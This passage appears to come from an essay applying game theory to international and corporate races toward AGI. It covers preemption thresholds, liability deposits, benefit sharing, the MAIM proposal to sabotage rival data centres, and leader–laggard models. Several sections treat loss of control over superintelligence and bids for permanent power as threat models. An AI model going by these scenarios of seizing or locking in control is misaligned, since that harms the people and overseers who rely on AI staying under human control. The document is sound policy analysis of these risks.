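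A player may also be unsure. Suppose it would certainly be first if it deployed now, and thinks that if it waits, the rival will hold back with probability b. With s at 0, it deploys only if

V > (I + bqD)/(1 − q).

| Chance that the rival holds back (b) | Threshold if D = 9 | Threshold if D = 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2.38 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 3.5 | 5.75 |

The top row is Tan's case. In the other rows, a worse catastrophe does deter, and the deterrent effect is stronger when the rival is more likely to hold back.

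The cancellation also depends on the rival deploying just as early, because the follower in Tan's model faces the same q as the leader. If the rival instead deployed somewhat later, when safety research had cut the risk from 20% to 15%, a player with V at 2 would still deploy first with D at 9 but would wait with D above 12.

Tan writes about the loser's loss of sovereignty but leaves that loss, L, out of his formulas. If the AGI works, a follower with no share gets zero, the same as if nobody had built it. Adding L to the follower's losses lowers the preemption threshold by L when s is 0, so players who dread living under the winner would deploy even sooner than his model predicts.

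### Rivals who can still slow down

Danger can restrain rivals who are already racing if they can respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety. A disaster ends both firms' profits, so they share the loss, as in Tan's model, but the leader can reduce the risk by pausing.

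At low risk, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. At high risk, it is an equilibrium for both to keep a safe pace, but not for both to race constantly. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria. In one example from this middle range, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that never slows down. The firm earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profits if it slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, and 0.345 if it races throughout. It therefore races, although both firms would do better if both kept a safe pace. Tan's assumption about the rival selects the worse equilibrium.

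The firms in this model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if they also cared about the harm to society, restraint would be easier to sustain.

Secrecy makes restraint harder when risk is in the middle range. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a system, it can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts, so the firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay before the rival reacts is short enough. When risk is high, they can sustain a safe pace however long the delay is. An outside evaluator with access to a firm's unreleased models could shorten the delay.

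What rivals believe about each other matters too. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms can stop for good but cannot restart, and each fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. In one of their examples, disaster is a serious risk for as long as development continues. If a firm takes two periods on average to notice that its rival has stopped, their formulas give the following results:

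| Chance each firm gives its rival of being willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Every equilibrium ends in disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Both immediate stopping and endless racing are equilibria |
| Above about 17% | Firms willing to stop are unlikely to race forever |

The percentages are low because development is so dangerous in this example, and real rivals might need much more trust.

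These results favour negotiating before either side concludes that the other will race whatever happens. b is higher then, so warnings about a catastrophe have more effect. Tan's discussion of verification also supports acting early. If inspectors can show that a rival is years from being able to deploy AGI, the leader has time to work on safety. Late in the race, the same information could lead the side that is behind to rush out an unsafe system before it loses.

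But being in a race doesn't necessarily reduce b to zero. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

### Warning disasters

Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that might persuade governments to take the danger seriously, would not slow the race by itself, because it would raise the players' estimates of D, which cancels out. His examples include a trading system that sets off a financial crash and a program that cuts power to hospitals while balancing the electricity grid.

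Fear of a shared catastrophe could even speed up the race if each player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Leading then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium, equal to D times the gap between the rival's risk and the player's own. If a player puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 30%, the premium is 0.9 when D is 9 and 1.8 when D is 18. A player that comes to fear catastrophe more would then be keener to deploy first.

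But a disaster would probably also change the players' estimates of q, and q doesn't cancel out. A leader is less likely to get the prize if its system is likely to fail. In the example with s at 0, raising q from 20% to 60% doubles the preemption threshold from 1.25 to 2.5, so a player with V at 2 would no longer want to deploy first. A disaster that both governments saw might also raise b, by giving each a reason to think the other had become more cautious. Evidence that AI systems fail more often than their makers expected should therefore slow a race more than evidence that a failure would be worse than expected. Tan allows that a severe enough disaster could help by leading governments to change the payoffs.

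### Making the leader pay

In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan argues that rivals can't rely on trust and must restructure the game. He proposes, among other things, making whoever deploys unsafe AGI pay an additional cost. A regulator would require a large deposit in advance, for instance in an escrow account, and return it after a safe deployment. A player that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose the deposit whether or not a disaster followed. Only the leader risks this money, so the loss doesn't cancel out between rivals.

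Tan calculates that the liability has to reach 2D, because each of the two players would lose D in a catastrophe. Players would then deploy only if the expected gains outweighed the expected losses to both. A liability of D would be enough to prevent deployments in the original suicide region.

He concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but suggests that smaller deposits would still help, especially against disasters that people could survive. His formula gives a larger deposit than his proposal needs. It assumes the leader pays only if the AI causes a catastrophe, but under the proposal the leader would always lose the deposit after an uncertified deployment. A deposit of 2qD would therefore have the same effect. In the example, that is 3.6 instead of 18, though it would still be unaffordable if D were human extinction.

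Governments could impose such a scheme on companies. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study firms that are liable for part of the harm their own systems cause. In their model, firms stop deploying prematurely once the technology becomes dangerous enough. A firm can avoid the liability by waiting, which Tan's follower can't do. Choi and colleagues also recommend reducing the advantage of moving first, since liability alone doesn't remove the pressure to get ahead.

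States are harder to hold liable because no regulator has authority over them. A deposit that a government kept in its own banks would not deter it. Its rivals or a neutral custodian would have to hold the assets and be able to keep them, but an actor that had locked in control could take them back. Tan admits that even a player certain to lose its deposit might think total dominance worth the loss.

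Safety certificates also don't address the danger of lock-in. An AI system that reliably obeys its owner might pass every alignment test and still be what someone needs to rule permanently. Making AI safer can even turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because a bid for control becomes less likely to end in disaster.

### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is a treaty that gives the follower a share of the gains, a version of the earlier "windfall clause" proposal for distributing the benefits of AI. If the share is one half, neither player gains by leading. In the example, a share of 39% is enough to prevent deployments that would do more harm than good to the two players together. If D doubles, the required share rises to 44%, but it never exceeds one half.

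In the lock-in game, sharing lowers both L and W, because the winner gives up part of what it would have gained and the loser keeps part of what it values. Suppose both risks are 5% and D is 9, and that sharing reduces W and L from 1 to 0.4. Fear (P − S) falls from 0.95 to 0.38, and greed (T − R) falls from 0.5 to −0.07. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, but a player still does better by holding back only if it is at least 84% sure that its rival will too.

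Money alone may not lower L very much. A government that fears foreign rule wants to keep its independence, which a payment doesn't protect. The loser would also have to trust the winner to keep its promise, as China would have to with the benefits that Aschenbrenner would offer it.

Rivals might therefore want to build the guarantee into the technology before anyone wins. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose AI chips with a secure processor that lets others verify what the chip has done and will do. Possible uses include guaranteeing sovereignty and a balance of power. If two blocs didn't trust each other, each could supply a processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs disagreed.

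Such chips could protect the loser's share only while the winner depended on them. Aarne and Petrie recognise that a state might secretly make chips without the mechanism. They focus on detecting violations and assume that the threat of retaliation would then deter them. A sharing agreement would therefore also have to leave the loser strong enough to retaliate.

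## Chicken, commitment and brinkmanship

The threat of retaliation works best on a player that would rather give way than fight, as both players would in chicken. Each would take sole control if the rival stood aside (T exceeds R), but would rather live under the rival's control than have both bid for it (S exceeds P). In the model of a bid for control, the payoffs have this order when a lone bid is fairly safe and a second bid adds a lot of danger.

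Avoiding a clash doesn't prevent lock-in here. If one player can be relied on to give way, the other bids unopposed and wins permanent control 95% of the time when q1 is 5%.

### Whether submission is better than ruin

During the Cold War, people in the West argued about whether they would rather be "red than dead" or "dead than red". Rivals are playing chicken only if each would rather live under the other than risk ruin. A player that would rather risk ruin has fear in the technical sense, so it faces a prisoner's dilemma if it also has greed and a stag hunt if it doesn't.

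The choice is rarely between submission and certain death, because a player that fights may win. With W = 1, D = 9 and q1 = 5%, a player does better to give way only if L, its loss from the rival's permanent rule, is below these limits:

| Chance that a clash ends in catastrophe (q2) | Highest L at which giving way is better |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3.2 |
| 60% | 6.3 |
| 100% | 9 |

The first row is the earlier example of chicken, in which a player gives way only if it considers the rival's rule at most slightly more than a third as bad as a catastrophe. Unless a clash is certain to cause a catastrophe, some players that consider the rival's rule the lesser evil will not give way.

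Rulers and their subjects may weigh submitting against fighting differently. A dictator who expects the winner to execute him loses about as much by submitting as by fighting. Many of his subjects might see little difference between two authoritarian governments, but the dictator decides whether to fight.

Some countries threatened with invasion have given way, and others have fought. In March 1939 the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, submitted to Hitler after Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Six months later Poland fought. Germany occupied both countries, and the occupations ended in 1945 because other countries defeated Germany. Nobody could expect such a rescue from permanent control, so giving way to it would do more harm than these examples suggest.

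### How often both players make a bid

When neither player can predict which of them will give way, the equilibrium in which both choose at random describes their situation. As in Clifton's version of chicken, each seeks control just often enough that the other does equally well either way. In the earlier example, where T = 0.5, R = 0, S = −1.4 and P = −2.7, that probability is

p = (T − R)/[(T − R) + (S − P)] = 0.5/(0.5 + 1.3) ≈ 28%.

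If both players seek control 28% of the time, both do so 8% of the time, exactly one does 40% of the time, and neither does 52% of the time. Someone gains permanent control in 44% of cases. Each player's expected payoff is −0.39, although both would get 0 if they could rely on each other's restraint. The 28% can also represent each side's uncertainty about what the other has decided, so the result doesn't require players to choose at random.

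The more the players dread each other's rule, the more often they bid, because a clash no longer looks much worse than submission.

| L | Each seeks control | Both do | Neither does | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 8% | 52% | 4% |
| 2 | 42% | 17% | 34% | 8% |
| 3 | 83% | 69% | 3% | 22% |

A more dangerous clash has the opposite effect. If L stays at 1 and q2 rises from 30% to 50%, each player bids only 14% of the time, and the total risk of catastrophe falls by half, to about 2%. The risk falls only if both players know how dangerous a clash would be.

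A mediator could prevent clashes altogether by drawing a plan at random and privately telling each player only its own part. In 56% of draws both hold back, in 22% only the first player bids, and in 22% only the second does. A player told to hold back knows there is a 28% chance that its rival was told to bid, which is just enough to make obeying worthwhile. A player told to bid knows that its rival will hold back, so both obey, and each has an expected payoff of −0.20 instead of −0.39. But someone still gains permanent control 42% of the time. A mediator that always told both to hold back would fail, because each would know that it could bid unopposed.

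John Duffy and Nick Feltovich tested this idea in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (2010) by having subjects play chicken, in some sessions with private recommendations drawn from probabilities that everyone knew. Without recommendations, people behaved much as the random equilibrium predicts. They followed recommendations only if obeying was in each player's interest when the other obeyed, and only if the result was better than the ordinary equilibria. One set of recommendations would have paid very well if everyone had followed it, but it gave people a reason to cheat, and they didn't follow it. Rivals for permanent control would have to accept much more risk than these subjects did, because the loser of the lottery might never get to play again.

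### Commitment and the threat that leaves something to chance

A player can also try to get the outcome it prefers by moving first. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. In the example, a player that visibly can't withdraw its bid leaves the rival a choice between −1.4 and −2.7. The rival gives way, and the committed player gets 0.5. The strategist Herman Kahn compared the tactic to a driver throwing the steering wheel out of the window in view of the other driver.

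A commitment works only if the rival notices it in time and has not made one of its own. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", for launching its missiles after an attack, but kept it secret, so the system could hardly deter anyone. If both sides commit at once, each gets −2.7, so deciding whether to commit is also a game of chicken.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the dead hand as a precedent for letting AI make launch decisions. They think doing so might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They also note that advanced AI might let countries bind themselves in new ways, which would make both cooperation and coercion easier. If so, rivals could make threats as well as treaties irrevocable.

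Many threats are too destructive to be believable. Hardly anyone expects a government to start a nuclear war on purpose over a limited dispute, for example. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government takes steps that could lead to war even if nobody chooses it. In brinkmanship, each side lets this shared risk grow, hoping the other will give way first.

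Suppose a player can give way today or hold out for one more day. It thinks the rival will give way with probability y. If the rival doesn't, there is a risk r of a clash during the day, and if no clash occurs the player gives way itself. Holding out is the better choice if

y(T − S) > (1 − y) × r × (S − P).

If L is 1 and there is only a 10% chance that the rival gives way, the player should hold out whenever the risk of a clash is below 16%. That limit rises to 45% if L is 2, and if L is 3 the player should hold out whatever the risk. Brinkmanship therefore favours the side that fears submission more, or can convince the other that it does, so both sides have reason to exaggerate their fear.

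The Cuban Missile Crisis is the standard example. In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles and imposed a naval blockade instead of attacking, which left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to decide whether to challenge it. Neither man wanted a nuclear war, but neither fully controlled his own forces. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without permission from Moscow, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. The same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

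Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, so the crisis ended in a bargain that a game with two choices leaves out. The rivalry continued after Khrushchev's retreat. The Soviet Union kept building missiles and had roughly caught up with the United States by the early 1970s.

### Nuclear deterrence as chicken and as a stag hunt

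Some writers call nuclear deterrence chicken and others call it a stag hunt, often because they have different choices in mind. In a crisis like the one over Cuba, each government chooses whether to stand firm or back down. That choice is a game of chicken because standing firm alone wins the dispute, backing down alone loses it, and war is worse than losing.

The other choice is whether to launch the weapons. Suppose each side can retaliate after an attack, but striking first destroys part of the other's arsenal. The following numbers are invented.

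| | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −100, −60 |
| A strikes | −60, −100 | −80, −80 |

Neither side wants to attack a rival that will refrain, since the attacker would lose 60 from retaliation. But if A is sure that B will strike, A does better to strike too, because that reduces its loss from 100 to 80. The only motive to attack is fear, not greed, so this is a stag hunt, and a false alarm alone could start the war.

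Whether the game stays a stag hunt depends on how secure the weapons are. If a first strike couldn't reduce the damage from retaliation, neither side would have a reason to strike out of fear, and the game would become harmony. If a first strike could disarm the enemy completely, the attacker would suffer no retaliation. A government that wanted to rule alone would then have a reason to strike out of greed as well as fear, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make such a strike possible. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts it.

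A government racing to build superintelligence can face a choice about whether to stand firm in a crisis and another about whether to strike first. It stands firm by refusing to stop its programme, and if Aschenbrenner is right, the finished system would give it the means to strike first.

### Why permanence invites attack

Giving way in 1962 was tolerable for Khrushchev because the Soviet Union could still rearm and resist later. A state that gives way to a successful bid for permanent control loses that ability permanently. This makes submission much worse, so the game is chicken under fewer conditions. It also makes concessions harder to accept beforehand, since even a small one might be the last that the weaker side can refuse.

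As in Tingley's bargaining experiments, a side that is about to fall behind has reason to fight while it still can. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the general explanation. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be some division that both prefer to fighting. But if one side is gaining strength, it can't credibly promise to respect that division later. This commitment problem can cause war even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

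Suppose control of the future is worth 100. If the rivals fight today, each has an even chance of winning and loses 20 in the war, so each can expect 30. If they wait, one side will soon be strong enough to take everything. Both would prefer a peaceful 65–35 split to war, but the stronger side could take back the other's 35 once it had pulled ahead. The weaker side therefore attacks unless it can get something now that is worth at least 30 and that the other side can't take back.

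Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) stresses that the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and rapid. If the same shift took ten years, the weaker side's prospects in a war would fall by only 3 a year, and the stronger side could keep the peace by handing over 3 each year. An AI system that improved itself within months might leave no time for such transfers.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely, but more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. This fits Fearon's argument if the leader expects its rivals to catch up, because its relative strength would then be about to decline. The leader may also lose less by attacking, because it already has the better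 technology. The paper's revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

According to the revised paper, leaders are most likely to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, points out that this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely, but few advisers would want to keep that information from their leaders.

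### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

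The argument begins with a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. The threatened state therefore has reason to disable the project before it is finished. It could start by secretly sabotaging training runs, move on to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. If every state expects this response, none should try to gain a monopoly.

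Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the targets are vulnerable. The best AI systems require billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that they would be hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

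The proposal includes measures to keep this from turning into a general war. States would tell each other which projects they would attack and in what order they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, allow inspections, and avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that they seem to be preparing a bid. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push rivals towards a treaty, because it gives them a reason to accept inspection and a way to stop anyone who cheats.

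Under MAIM, a player whose rival seeks control can try to restore the position in which nobody has it, instead of submitting or making its own bid. Most of the debate about MAIM is over whether a state would know when to do this, whether it would dare to, and whether the attempt would work.

#### Knowing when to strike

The main red line that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. David Abecassis thinks this line comes too late, as he writes in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A recursion might happen too quickly for anyone to respond, and until it starts, the systems involved may look like ordinary tools for writing software. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Rendall and colleagues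 think using AI agents to develop AI may already be an early stage of this process.

Drawing the line earlier raises other difficulties. Abecassis notes that progress tends to be general, so a model built to write better software is likely to be better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what their own models will be able to do, and further training or better tools can improve a model after they have tested it. Foreign spies would have to judge all this from a distance. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold likewise argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's supporters admit.

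Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage could force a rival to accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would already need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could threaten other targets instead, but Abecassis knows of no precedent for that and expects states to resist such blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But the victim of such an attack would know at once that it had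 been attacked. A vague red line works less well when the forbidden act is also hard to see, because a state may believe it hasn't crossed the line when its rival believes it has.

#### Whether sabotage would work

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. If an attack disrupts a model's training, developers can return to a saved copy. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but it probably affected only 11% of those it could have. AI hardware varies in design and ownership, and its operators could switch off the power before an attack had spread to all of it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls that he and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had earlier objected that the United States and China would each have to hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland, which neither could do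 without nuclear weapons.

Even effective sabotage may not deter a state from making a bid. Rehman and his colleagues argued that a state whose project is destroyed ends up in much the same position as one that gave it up voluntarily. If that is right, a state loses nothing by trying, and any chance of success makes a bid worthwhile. In the chicken example, where T − R is 0.5, a state that would end up 0.1 worse off after a failed bid than if it had held back would be deterred only if sabotage worked more than 83% of the time. If failure left it 0.5 worse off, a success rate above 50% would be enough.

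Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't deter the rival. Each attack warns the rival of worse to come. The rival has to spend resources protecting its project, which leaves less for research, and it reveals its intentions if it continues anyway. They also want to link the most serious threats to the most dangerous methods, so that a determined rival would choose safer ones. These are real benefits if the threatened state uses the time to catch up or negotiate, but otherwise sabotage only postpones lock-in.

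In exercises where people play the governments involved in an AI crisis, Abecassis has repeatedly seen the American and Chinese teams secretly sabotage each other's projects. Both projects continue, but more slowly. He calls this dynamic stable, and has yet to see even unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or missile strikes halt AI development.

Root reaches a similar result with game theory. In the one-round game, which is a prisoner's dilemma, the United States and China both choose sabotage. Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the competition less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes accumulating risks to both countries, such as misuse, proliferation or AI systems with the wrong goals. If Root is right about the starting point, the two countries sabotage each other as they race,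 whereas MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to prevent the race.

#### Whether anyone would dare

A state considering sabotage has to weigh the risk of war against what it would lose by giving way, and the same comparison determines whether it is playing chicken. Suppose sabotage stops the rival's bid half the time, and a war would be as bad as a catastrophe. If L is 1, sabotage is better than giving way only if the chance of war is below about 8%. If L is 9, sabotage is better unless war is certain. The threat of sabotage is therefore most believable from a state that isn't playing chicken, because it considers giving way about as bad as catastrophe.

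In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that MAIM assumes China would rather risk war than let the United States dominate it, and that the United States would rather accept limits on its AI than fight China. Delaney adds a supporting point in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. If the United States lost control of its superintelligence, the system could disempower both countries, which would be no better for China than American domination.

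But Wildeford and Delaney aren't sure that China's leaders would take the risk. The American nuclear review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be an even greater provocation. The leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, particularly if they doubted that superintelligence would be decisive or that sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Khoja use the American threat to show that vague deterrence works, but the same threat could deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

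The United States could encourage such doubts. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy of promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortifying AI projects and hiding their progress. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good communication about red lines. This is the commitment tactic from chicken, and it would fail disastrously if China had already committed to striking.

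Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear the opposite problem, that states would be too ready to attack. Each state would watch the other's AI projects "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misunderstanding could start a war. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two states could both expect to win. They also warn that one state might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already compromised its computers.

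Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. They reject comparisons with the retaliation that nuclear deterrence depends on, because MAIM means stopping a project before it succeeds, as in the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. They also regard sabotage as self-defence against the real aggression, a bid for total dominance. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so its case doesn't show that nuclear powers could sabotage each other's most valuable projects without starting a war.

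MAIM also does little about lock-in within a country. A foreign government might risk war to avoid being dominated, but probably not to save another country's citizens from their own rulers. Wildeford and Delaney point out that if MAIM worked, it would lock in the current balance of power between states and rule out using AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

### Protecting AI projects instead of threatening them

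Mazarr proposes almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence about them, and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. Each would also hide, disperse and defend its own AI infrastructure and prepare its society for attacks that use AI. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas MAIM would make first strikes routine. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

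Abecassis would keep the threat of force but apply it much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. These are easier for rivals to observe than automated research, and rivals would have more time to respond. However, this would delay some of AI's benefits.

Mazarr's approach depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, through many small advances, and that turning them into military power will take years. No single lead would then be decisive, and the case for a preventive attack would be weak. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. The defences that protect a peaceful programme from attack would then protect a bid for permanent control just as well, and rivals would have reason to strike before the defences were complete.

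## Unequal rivals and mistaken beliefs

Most of the games so far give both rivals the same payoffs. Real rivals may differ in strength or ambition, and Rendall and colleagues expect even responsible actors to disagree about what is safe. Two governments studying the same technology can therefore be playing different games.

The earlier stag hunt, with W = L = 1, D = 9 and catastrophe risks of 20% and 25%, changes if B values permanent control at 3 while A still values it at 1. A would still hold back if B did. But B's payoff from seeking control alone rises from −1 to 0.6, which gives B the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. B seeks control whatever A does, and A, knowing this, does better to seek it too. A ends up with −2.25 and B with −1.5, although both would get 0 from mutual restraint.

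If the players know each other's payoffs, the combination of their games determines what happens.

| First player's game | Second player's game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Both seek control |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken or harmony | Only the first player seeks control |
| Chicken | Harmony | Only the first player seeks control |
| Stag hunt | Harmony | Both hold back |
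| Stag hunt | Chicken | No stable pair of definite choices |

In the last row, the first player wants to match the other's choice and the second wants to do the opposite. One of them always has a reason to switch, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if neither player has greed.

### A leader and a laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, models how the game changes when one state is ahead in building superintelligence. In its model, each state either races or pauses to work on safety. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while a winner that paused has none. The 15% is based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control.

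Four quantities determine the payoffs:

- The capability gap is the leader's head start, which is zero at parity.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. If it is W, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, so a catastrophe gives both states −C.
- σ measures uncertainty. The smaller it is, the more reliably the stronger state wins.

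This W plays the same role as enmity in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. It differs from the W in the model of a bid, which is the value of winning permanent control.

Suppose the winner's advantage is 1 and σ is 0.1. If the states are equally capable, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Let r be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state has greed if C is below 5.18r − 1, and fear if C is below 19.73r − 1. When the states are equally capable, r is 0.5, so the limits are about 1.6 and 8.9.

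| C at parity | Game | Roussel and colleagues' name | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Prisoner's dilemma | Preemption | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Stag hunt | Trust | Both race or both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Harmony | Safe harmony | Both pause |

With a winner's advantage of 1, a safe loss is worth zero, so C is the gap between defeat and catastrophe divided by the gap between victory and defeat. In the terms of the earlier model of a bid, C equals (D − L)/(W + L). Rivals with W = L = 1 and D = 9 have a C of 4, so their problem is trust. If L rises to 9, defeat is as bad as catastrophe, C falls to zero, and both rivals race.

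Both limits fall if losing is less harmful or luck matters more. Lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7 reduces them to 0.8 and 5.9, and raising σ to 0.2 instead reduces them to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one state always wins, and σ only affects how much the winner depends on luck.

A gap in capability moves the limits for the two states in opposite directions.

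| Capability gap | Leader has greed if C is below | Leader has fear if C is below | Laggard has greed if C is below | Laggard has fear if C is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.3 |
| 0.20 | never | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When the gap is 0.05 and C is 2, the leader is in a stag hunt and the laggard is in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race, although the leader would have kept to a pause if the laggard had too.

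With a gap of 0.2, a fourth outcome appears when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call it subversion: the leader pauses and the laggard races. When C is 2, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and its payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. The leader can foresee this but still pauses, because it gets 0.51 by pausing and 0.45 by racing. It is already the likely winner, and if it raced, its own victory would carry the 15% risk. The overall risk of catastrophe is about 6% under subversion, compared with 15% if both states race.

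The leader in this model can't respond once it has chosen to pause. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time. A leader may then pause while its rival races to catch up, after which both keep a safe pace. This works only if safety research isn't too far behind. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

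Experimental evidence for subversion is tentative. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that, among 338 participants, those who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. This analysis was exploratory, and the statistical significance of the result depended on which other variables the researchers included. The opponent's previous choice predicted a player's choice more reliably. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against the idea that greater danger makes people pause. But the risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it, whereas uncontrolled superintelligence would harm both states.

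In this model, a successful moratorium can still end in lock-in. After both states pause, one of them still wins, with the same odds as if both had raced, and nothing prevents the winner from entrenching itself. The moratorium itself may also be some way off. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language essay on the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still think racing is worth the danger. It adds that problems of trust and verification could block a moratorium even if it served both states' interests.

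### The most reckless player

Only the winner's caution matters in that model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes instead that the least restricted system can cause a catastrophe, whoever owns it. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more powerful in the contest that follows, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Each player's payoff is 0 for defeat, −1 for catastrophe and π for victory, where π can differ between players.

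A player with tighter restrictions than its rival gains by loosening them to the rival's level, because the rival's system has already set the risk. So in equilibrium all players are equally reckless, and the player that values victory most determines how reckless. Everyone abandoning all restrictions is always an equilibrium. The figures below come from Polborn's numerical example and describe the safest equilibrium, where α measures how decisive a small advantage in power is.

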